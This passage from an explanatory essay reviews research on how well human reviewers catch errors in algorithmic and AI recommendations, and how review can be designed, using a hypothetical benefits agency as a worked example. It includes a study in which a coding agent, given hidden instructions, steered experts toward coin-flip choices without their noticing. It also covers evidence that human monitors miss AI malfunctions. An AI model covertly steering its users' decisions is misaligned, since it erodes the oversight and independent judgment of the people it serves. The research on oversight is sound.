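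That result compares the staff's decisions with their own earlier ones. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared the same office's decisions with what the algorithm would have decided alone. Over four years, the algorithm would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and the workers reduced it to 9%. In interviews, the workers said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for things the algorithm handled badly. Both results can be true, because a tool can leave an office's disparity about the same if the staff undo much of what the tool would have added.

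*Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, tested a similar tool in a different county. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers had access to the tool, even though the workers didn't follow its predictions more closely. This fits the odd pattern in Allegheny. A score may help partly by freeing people to look at other things, in which case how often they agree with it is a poor measure of whether it helps.

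### Checking with nothing to check against

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in Switzerland with participants who had few of the Allegheny screeners' advantages. They asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict how American high-school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each pupil's profile listed nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. Participants received a recommended rank from either a statistical model or another person, and they knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 participants, the recommendation was final. The other 184 could change it, and they earned more if they got closer to the pupil's actual rank.

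The reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, and the changes made the predictions slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who could not make changes. The reviewers were also more confident in the result, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

Participants changed 60% of the worst recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles out, compared with 64% of the better ones, even though the worst should have been the easiest to improve. They also made smaller changes to the worst ones (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that their monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

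It is hard to see how participants could have succeeded, because the model had already used all nine facts they were given. When it badly misjudged a pupil, that pupil's profile was misleading, and someone rereading the profile would mostly find reasons to agree with the model. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn which of their changes had helped. The experiment is good evidence about reviewers who see only the model's inputs, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who can get more information, such as by phoning someone.

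Participants changed the model's recommendations as often as they changed another person's, but by slightly less. So greater deference to machines than to people explains little of the failure.

### Doctors shown wrong advice

Doctors have training and a patient's scan or history in front of them, which should help them catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

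| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an organisation that tested them only on those cases would have seen no reason to prefer the experienced reviewers. When the suggestion was wrong, even the experienced reviewers lost almost half their accuracy.

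Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

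Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave the doctors with sound advice 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with planted errors 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 28 points in each. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

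Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but bad information could explain much of it. A doctor who consults a textbook with a misprint will also do worse than one who has a sound copy, without being biased towards textbooks. The trial had no group without advice and none that got the same errors from a colleague. The first group's score therefore includes whatever help ChatGPT gave, and some of the gap is the loss of that help. To show automation bias in the strict sense, researchers would have to show that doctors accepted a recommendation even though the case notes contradicted it. The patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way, but the distinction matters for the remedy, because a doctor who ignores contrary evidence needs a different kind of help from one who never had such evidence. The trial also had no group of doctors without the course, so it can't show whether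 the course helped.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) came closer to that test by giving physicians evidence that the AI was wrong. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw at once whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, since the drug worked equally well for everybody. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated patients. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

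| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians were about right for the patients with the discouraging label. They had treated about half of these patients, which is a fair test of a drug. They left only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, so they saw little of what happens without the drug. The label influenced whom they treated, and therefore what evidence they saw. Similarly, when a benefits office investigates only flagged claims, the flags determine what evidence it sees.

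That can't excuse the second result, because the physicians left most of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, saw 70% of them recover, and still rated the drug at 47 out of 100. In the first experiment, the only one in which physicians were asked whether the AI was reliable, those who considered it reliable were no more likely to follow its labels than those who didn't.

Vinas and colleagues are cautious about applying this result to a real clinic. The disease was unknown, the patients had no history, and the participants weren't told whether the AI had been validated, so following it may have been reasonable for a doctor used to working from protocols. All the participants believed the labels came from an AI, so we don't know whether they would have trusted a colleague's labels as much. Timing may also matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal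 and colleagues (2024) found that wrong algorithmic advice misled people judging fictitious defendants, especially when they saw it before making up their own minds.

### Whose overrides are worth having

Averages can hide differences between reviewers. American judges often see a risk score when they set bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that such scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges frequently override them. It is hard to know whether they are right to do so, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have offended if released.

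*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges who received similar defendants more or less at random. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The good judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less prone to overreact to striking events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account helps to explain the difference. A judge may notice a gang tattoo or signs of remorse in the courtroom, which the data don't record and which may be relevant. She may also be swayed by the defendant's demeanour or her own fatigue. When she overrides the score, she can't easily tell whether she is responding to useful information or to these other influences.

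*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows a similar spread. It covers 1,300 assessments in which doctors diagnosed ear conditions from images before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI helped overall, since the doctors corrected 384 of their initial errors and abandoned only 46 correct diagnoses. In 499 assessments, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Doctors who switched to the AI's answer were right 96% of the time, while those who rejected it were right in 33 of 104 cases. When they rejected it, professors and senior residents were right in somewhat under half of cases, and junior residents in only eight of 48.

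When a decision has two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help on average only if they are right more than half the time. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a reviewer in 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, and the model will be right in about 69% of those. If the reviewer always follows her own judgment, the final decisions will be right in 80% of cases, the same as if she had worked without the model. She can improve on the model's accuracy only by limiting her overrides to disagreements where she has good reason to think she is right.

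This fits the review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) discussed earlier, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide between options, as reviewers do.

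The experiments date from 2020 to the middle of 2023, and models have improved greatly since. If the split still holds, this improvement means that reviewers now do harm on more tasks. Medical Economics reports on an essay in JAMA that extends this argument to medicine and suggests that physicians who oversee AI care might make it worse for patients.

An organisation can learn only so much from the average, for two reasons. First, in many experiments, including Sele and Chugunova's, the person and the AI saw the same material, whereas a caseworker who can question a claimant may have information the AI lacks. Second, the comparison is with whichever of the two did better on the whole task. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents the most harmful errors, because a count of right answers doesn't measure how much harm each error does.

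### When no answer is wrong

A lot of professional work consists of choices where either option is defensible, so there is no error for a reviewer to catch. We can still ask whether the choice was the reviewer's own. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work and the expert makes the decisions that matter.

To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 professionals in causal analysis spend about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They analysed data from a fictitious farming cooperative to estimate the effect of a farm advisory programme, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The analysis included four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour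 in each choice and in the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying anything, and to switch if the data clearly favoured the other option.

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Participants who had already chosen an option were also much more likely to abandon it if the agent favoured the alternative.

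The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's lean on that question moved it by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result is replicated, it would mean the agent had largely settled the outcome before participants reached the question the cooperative cared about, which would be a concern for any organisation that reserves only the last decision for a person.

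Afterwards, participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who read those justifications would have seen competent reasoning and no sign that it stemmed from a coin flip.

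The analysts did not necessarily do anything wrong. They heard an honest argument for a reasonable option and accepted it, as people often do with a colleague. The trial can't distinguish those who were persuaded from those who merely went along, and they had little reason to argue over an invented problem that they worked on for an hour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but the 72-point effect is too large for the late registration to explain. The main concern is scale. Analysts who adopt their colleagues' preferences will adopt different ones in different places, but thousands who use the same agent may all lean the same way, each believing that they decided independently.

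### What separates the successes from the failures

The Allegheny screeners and the better bail judges had information about the individual case that the model lacked or had misread, while Sele and Chugunova's participants had no such information. This difference most plausibly explains why the results differ. It also fits Vaccaro and colleagues' result, since better information is one way a person can outperform the model.

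Seeing the evidence isn't sufficient, however. Dratsch's radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions about it. Unlike the radiologists, the screeners had not first seen a run of perfect answers, and they had facts to compare with the score, whereas a suspicious shadow is open to interpretation. Experience probably matters too, as the radiologists' and the ear doctors' results suggest, though I think experience of deciding without the model matters more than years in the job.

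Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on its form. Anyone who opens a family's file can see a zero where there should be a long record. The fault in Vinas and colleagues' classification was visible only across dozens of patients, and physicians missed it even though they saw every outcome.

Few studies have tested how well reviewers catch rare errors. The researchers planted errors in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of Qazi's cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product it had bought. Reviewers still missed many of them, and there is little reason to expect them to do better when only one case in 100 contains an error.

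For the benefits agency, a single figure such as 60% therefore hides the difference between two kinds of wrongly flagged claim. Suppose that 600 of the 950 wrong flags have a cause that a telephone call or a payslip would reveal, and that the caseworker clears 540 of those. The other 350 look suspicious to her too, and she clears 30 of them. She clears 570 in all, or 60%. Urging her to be more careful could help at most 60 more people in the first group. To help the second group, the agency would have to give her information that the model doesn't have, or fix the model.

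## Setting up the review: order, information, time and authority

The way the benefits agency arranges the caseworker's work partly determines how many of the 950 wrong flags she catches. The agency decides whether she sees the model's recommendation before she has formed a view, what else is on her screen, how long she has for each claim, and what happens to her if she wrongly overrides the model.

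### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The agency could hide the flag until the caseworker has read the claim and recorded her own decision. The flag would then serve as a second opinion without influencing her initial reading.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea along with two milder ones. In their online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and tried to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right for three meals in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before the suggestion appeared. These three delays worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

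| | Right answers, all meals | Right answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion shown after a delay | 57% | 27% |

The delays more than tripled people's success rate on meals the AI got wrong, but people who never saw the AI's advice did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people who had to wait or answer first also used good advice less.

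Experts face a similar trade-off. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's opinion together with the image. The other eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses. On the findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, their accuracy was:

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
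|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's opinion at once | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Taken at face value, judging first loses two points when the AI is right and gains four when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. With so few radiologists, chance could explain either difference. Still, the figures suggest that the benefits agency should try judging first on flagged cases, since about 70% of its flags are wrong, compared with just over 1% of its decisions not to flag.

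Radiologists who judged each image before seeing the AI's answer took no longer than the other group, with both averaging about 190 seconds per image. However, they then made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed, although the AI alone was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* describes the same reluctance to change answers in five cardiologists, who read 200 heart scans alone and then with an AI. Alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. That rate improved only slightly with the AI, although the AI marked every severe case correctly.

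The opposite happened in a trial published in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether judging first helps people cope with an AI that is breaking down. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had actually set the AI's recommendations to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also didn't match the sound. Half the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it.

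The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would score 50%. In the last block, those who had judged first scored 52% and the others scored 65%, the reverse of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. The initial answers of the physicians who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they were abandoning right answers for wrong ones. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

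The trial has several limits. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and nearly half had no professional experience. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order, and the last block combined bad advice with mismatched pictures, so the trial can't separate their effects. Few real systems drop from 90% reliability to zero within 40 cases, though a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

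The veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, kept their first answers even when they should have changed them. The physicians, who rated their own skill with heart sounds as moderate, abandoned their first answers. Committing to an answer first seems to protect people only if they have good reason to stand by it, for example when a caseworker has a payslip that contradicts the flag.

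Hiding the recommendation achieves nothing if the caseworker's queue contains only flagged claims, because she knows the recommendation before she opens the file. The agency could mix in the 500 unflagged claims it already planned to sample. About 73% of her queue would still be flagged, but she could no longer be sure whether any given claim was.

### What the reviewer sees

In two studies, explaining an AI's recommendations did not help people reject the wrong ones, although many designers expect it to. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three sets of tasks, with an AI about as accurate as the people using it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and brought no further gain in accuracy. In a newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the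 share of cases in which people relied on the advice appropriately by two to four percentage points. This improvement came from accepting more of the correct advice, since people overrode wrong advice about as often with an explanation (37.7%) as without one (40.0%).

The form of the explanation also affects accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, some with no help and some with output from the language model GPT-4. The output was only a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked without help and 7.2 above those who saw only a diagnosis.

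Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians catch its errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), though the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjusting for this. The evidence of a risk is clearer for the ranked list, which imitates how doctors are taught to weigh alternatives. Radiologists who saw it followed the model's first choice in 80% of the cases where both diagnosis and explanation were wrong.

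A confidence score is easier to produce than an explanation, but by definition it doesn't flag mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, telling people how sure the AI was made no significant difference. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study of 272 people. Showing people how the AI had done on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, while stating its overall accuracy, the usual practice, did not. The participants didn't report understanding the system any better, so asking staff whether a display is helpful may be a poor way to choose one.

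At the benefits agency, such a display might show the caseworker that 31 of the last 40 self-employed claimants the model flagged for irregular deposits proved eligible. The agency can only produce that figure if it records how flagged claims turned out.

The reviewer could also get a warning about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning, following the team's earlier trial of planted errors. The 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two prompts, which the researchers call nudges: a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown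 with a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), or about 15 points higher in each of the three cases with errors if the whole gain came from those cases. That is a worthwhile improvement from a change to the screen, in doctors who were already trained. According to the trial's registration, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, the training lasted at least ten hours and the trial ran at a single site in Lahore.

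The traffic light is a second opinion from other models, so it can only be as good as they are. Those models may spot a planted error more easily than one of ChatGPT's own, since models trained on similar material can share mistakes. A green light on a wrong recommendation might also make a doctor less careful, and an average score would hide that. The trial tested both prompts together, though Wang's result suggests that the benchmark figure contributed little. An agency could get a more independent warning by having software compare each flagged claim with payroll records and show a red light when they conflict.

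Reviewers can also be shown the evidence itself, but its effect depends on how they use it. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people searched the web to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, perhaps because they had looked for supporting evidence. In the other experiment, 192 people worked on hard questions, three-quarters of which GPT-4 got right. Those who first read arguments for both possible answers were more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but no more accurate overall.

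Help with cases the model gets wrong matters more at an agency whose flags are mostly wrong than it did in that experiment. The caseworker's screen could show the strongest evidence that the claimant is eligible next to the reasons for the flag. It should also give her information the model didn't use, which no explanation of the model's score can replace.

### Minutes per case

If a caseworker spends ten minutes on each of the 1,350 flagged claims, half the time assumed earlier for a proper check, the review takes 225 hours, or six weeks' work. That gives her time to read each claim, compare payslips with bank statements, make a telephone call and note her reasons. At one minute each, the review takes 22.5 hours, but she only has time to read the summary and click on a decision.

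Suppose that ten-minute checks let her clear 570 wrong flags, as before, leaving 380 eligible people refused. Suppose also that, for 200 of the 600 wrong flags that a payslip or a call would reveal, the first page of the file already shows the mistake. With one minute per claim, she clears 180 of those 200 and no others, so 770 eligible people are refused. The agency saves 202.5 hours but wrongly refuses 390 more people, about one for every half hour saved. On the costs used earlier for Chow's rule, it saves about 12,000 in staff time and at most 16,000 in wrongful payments, but causes harm valued at 390,000.

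Real reviews have gone much faster than that. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a report by The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, describes one at Cigna, an American health insurer. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for. Company doctors then denied the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

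Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, that it matches codes without using AI, and that the review takes place after treatment and so denies nobody care. These points are relevant to how much harm the denials did, though a patient who has already had the test may still get the bill. But the sign-off still isn't a review, because the doctor adds nothing if matching codes is enough to decide a claim, and 1.2 seconds is too short to find out whether it is.

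In Poland, job centres used a computer questionnaire from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Officially the profile was advice and the clerk made the final decision. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100. They lacked time, feared their supervisors' reaction, or thought the computer was more objective than they were. A short questionnaire is unlikely to be right about 99 people in 100, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain why clerks made so few changes. The government abandoned the system in 2019. Like PxDx, it used fixed rules and no machine learning, but a clerk with a queue faces the same pressure with either kind of program.

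Reviewers who have too little time per case may also use that time poorly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly. An agency can help its staff focus in this way by sending them fewer cases, chosen as the section on deferral describes.

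Extra time helps reviewers catch only the errors they know how to recognise. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% when they had to apply the rules about which emissions count. The time participants spent on the whole task had almost no correlation with their accuracy, although those who took longer did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for other differences.

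### Who may override, and who pays for a mistake

A reviewer needs more than the formal power to change the result. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for an effective overseer: she can change the outcome, knows enough to see when it is wrong, is in a fit state to judge, and wants to do the job properly. The last condition depends a good deal on what the organisation rewards and punishes.

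Even a little extra work affects reviewers' decisions. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and overall accuracy didn't suffer. In signal detection terms, the extra work made them more inclined to accept figures but no worse at telling good ones from bad. At the benefits agency, where accepting is usually the mistake, that inclination would be harmful. Many organisations ask for a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the model. Asking for one when she agrees with it as well would remove the extra inclination to accept, and a refused claimant needs a reason anyway.

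Paying for accuracy had no effect in the same experiment, though the bonus was only 75 pence and went to the most accurate tenth. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with sceptics catching more errors and being more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. An agency might therefore avoid giving the whole review to the staff who are keenest on the new system.

Blame can distort decisions much more than typing does. On the costs used earlier (1,000 for a wrongful refusal and 400 for a wrongful payment), the caseworker should refuse a claim only if it is more than 71% likely to be ineligible. But if her manager hears about every wrongful payment from the auditors and seldom hears about a wrongful refusal, a wrongful payment might do her career five times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. To protect herself, she would then refuse any claim that is more than 17% likely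 to be ineligible. The average flagged claim is 30% likely to be ineligible, so she would refuse it even though, on the agency's own costs, she should pay it.

Research with mock juries suggests that doctors face similar pressure. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in NEJM AI in which people judged invented malpractice cases against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed the problem. Fewer jurors also ruled against the radiologist after learning the AI's error rate.

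Jurors see a doctor's decision to override the model only when it turned out to be wrong. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm spares the patient an unnecessary scan, but that decision never reaches court. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, is concerned that doctors will order extra tests to protect themselves. The trials were simulated, and Bettelheim notes that there are few real precedents. But doctors' behaviour depends on what they expect a jury to do, and coverage of this research may shape that expectation.

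The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators thought a control-panel light meant that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that in both cases many people and machines shared control, but responsibility fell on the operators who were there at the end. Public accounts concentrated on their mistakes, although designers and managers had created the conditions that led to them.

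Research on medical AI supports this. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendors, the health systems that adopted it or the regulators. The caseworker with one minute per claim is in the same position, because her name is on all 770 wrongful refusals even though she didn't set the threshold or the pace.

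The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that shield clinicians when an AI product harms a patient. Such a shield would be fairer to doctors who could not have caught the error. But if it protected doctors who follow bad advice and not those who override good advice, it would give doctors another reason to agree with the AI. Bernstein's group also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, but doctors need time to do this.

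The agency can do some of this without a new law. It can let a caseworker clear a flag on her own authority, since requiring a supervisor's signature to clear a flag but not to refuse payment has the same effect as Beck's extra typing. It can count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments when it judges her work. It can also tell auditors, managers and appeal officers that seven in ten flags are wrong, so that nobody treats an override as strange. Finally, it should specify what her job is in the review. Law professor Nicholson Price said in an interview with Michigan Law that asking someone to double-check results for accuracy is different from simply putting her in the process.

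### Keeping the skill

A reviewer uses the same skill to catch errors as to do the job alone, and she may get less practice at it when she works with a model. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators in 1983. The most discussed recent evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres and is reported in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025).

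At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. They used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

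| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less attentive without them.

Something besides the AI may have changed between the two periods the study compared. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more hurried. The last row of the table supports that doubt, because detection with the AI was lower than detection without it had been a few months earlier. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps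 than ordinary ones. A loss of skill could explain the lower detection only if it outweighed the AI's help. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients would explain it more simply. Doctors could also acquire a lazy habit in three months, but that is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations.

The study is therefore a reason to watch for skill loss, but only weak evidence of how large it is. Whether skill loss matters also depends on the job. If the AI is always available and nearly always right, a doctor who relies on it may still find more polyps than before. The loss does harm when the AI fails or is switched off, which are the cases a reviewer is there to handle.

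Having reviewers judge first may be worth keeping even where it doesn't improve accuracy, because Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making their own assessment may help physicians preserve their skill. A caseworker who records a decision on every claim before she sees the flag gets this practice daily. An agency that doesn't work this way could withhold the model's output entirely on one claim in ten. Out of 1,350 claims, she would then decide 135 without the model's help, which would add no hours because she would have read them anyway. New staff need more unaided practice than that, because somebody who joins after the model arrives will never have done the job without it unless the agency arranges it.

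### A checklist for the agency

1. Write down which mistakes the caseworker is there to catch. For each kind, name the document, record or telephone call that would reveal it to her. If there is none, fix the model or the data instead.
2. Time a few dozen proper checks and multiply by the number of claims. If the hours fall short, reduce the number of claims and leave the minutes alone.
3. Mix unflagged claims into the queue, and have her record a decision before the flag appears.
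4. Next to the flag, show how often similar flags have been wrong. Try out any written explanation on claims with known answers, and leave it out if staff reject no more of the wrong flags with it.
5. Have software warn her when another record contradicts the model.
6. Let her override without a second signature, and ask for a short reason whichever way she decides.
7. Count wrongful refusals against the agency's targets as well as wrongful payments. State in writing that the agency answers for errors by staff who followed the procedure.
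8. Start new staff on claims without the model, and keep some of those claims in everybody's work.
9. Give somebody else the job of noticing when the model gets worse. Only six of the 48 physicians noticed unprompted, and they had watched it fail ten times in a row.

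## What human review does to bias

At the benefits agency, the model wrongly flags 7.5% of eligible claimants in group A and 20% in group B. Suppose the agency refuses every flagged claim that the caseworker doesn't clear. The result for each group depends on the share of its wrong flags that she clears:

| Wrong flags she clears | Wrongly refused in group A | Wrongly refused in group B | Gap | Ratio of B to A |
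|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 (7.5%) | 380 (20%) | 12.5 points | 2.67 |
| 60% in both groups | 228 (3%) | 152 (8%) | 5 points | 2.67 |
| 60% in A, 40% in B | 228 (3%) | 228 (12%) | 9 points | 4 |
| 60% in A, 80% in B | 228 (3%) | 76 (4%) | 1 point | 1.33 |

If she clears 60% of the wrong flags in each group, the gap shrinks from 12.5 points to 5, but an eligible claimant in group B is still 2.67 times as likely as one in group A to lose the benefit. Clearing the same share of wrong flags in both groups doesn't change the ratio between their rates, so it can't remove a relative disparity that the model created. To bring group B's rate down to group A's 3%, she would have to clear 85% of group B's wrong flags.

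In the third row, the gap narrows by more than a quarter while the ratio rises by half. The agency could cite the gap and truthfully say that human review had reduced the disparity, while a claimants' group could cite the ratio and truthfully say that review had made it worse. The conclusion also depends on whether the ratio compares bad outcomes or good ones. Eligible people in group B kept their benefit at 0.86 times group A's rate before the review and at 0.91 times in the third row, which looks like an improvement.

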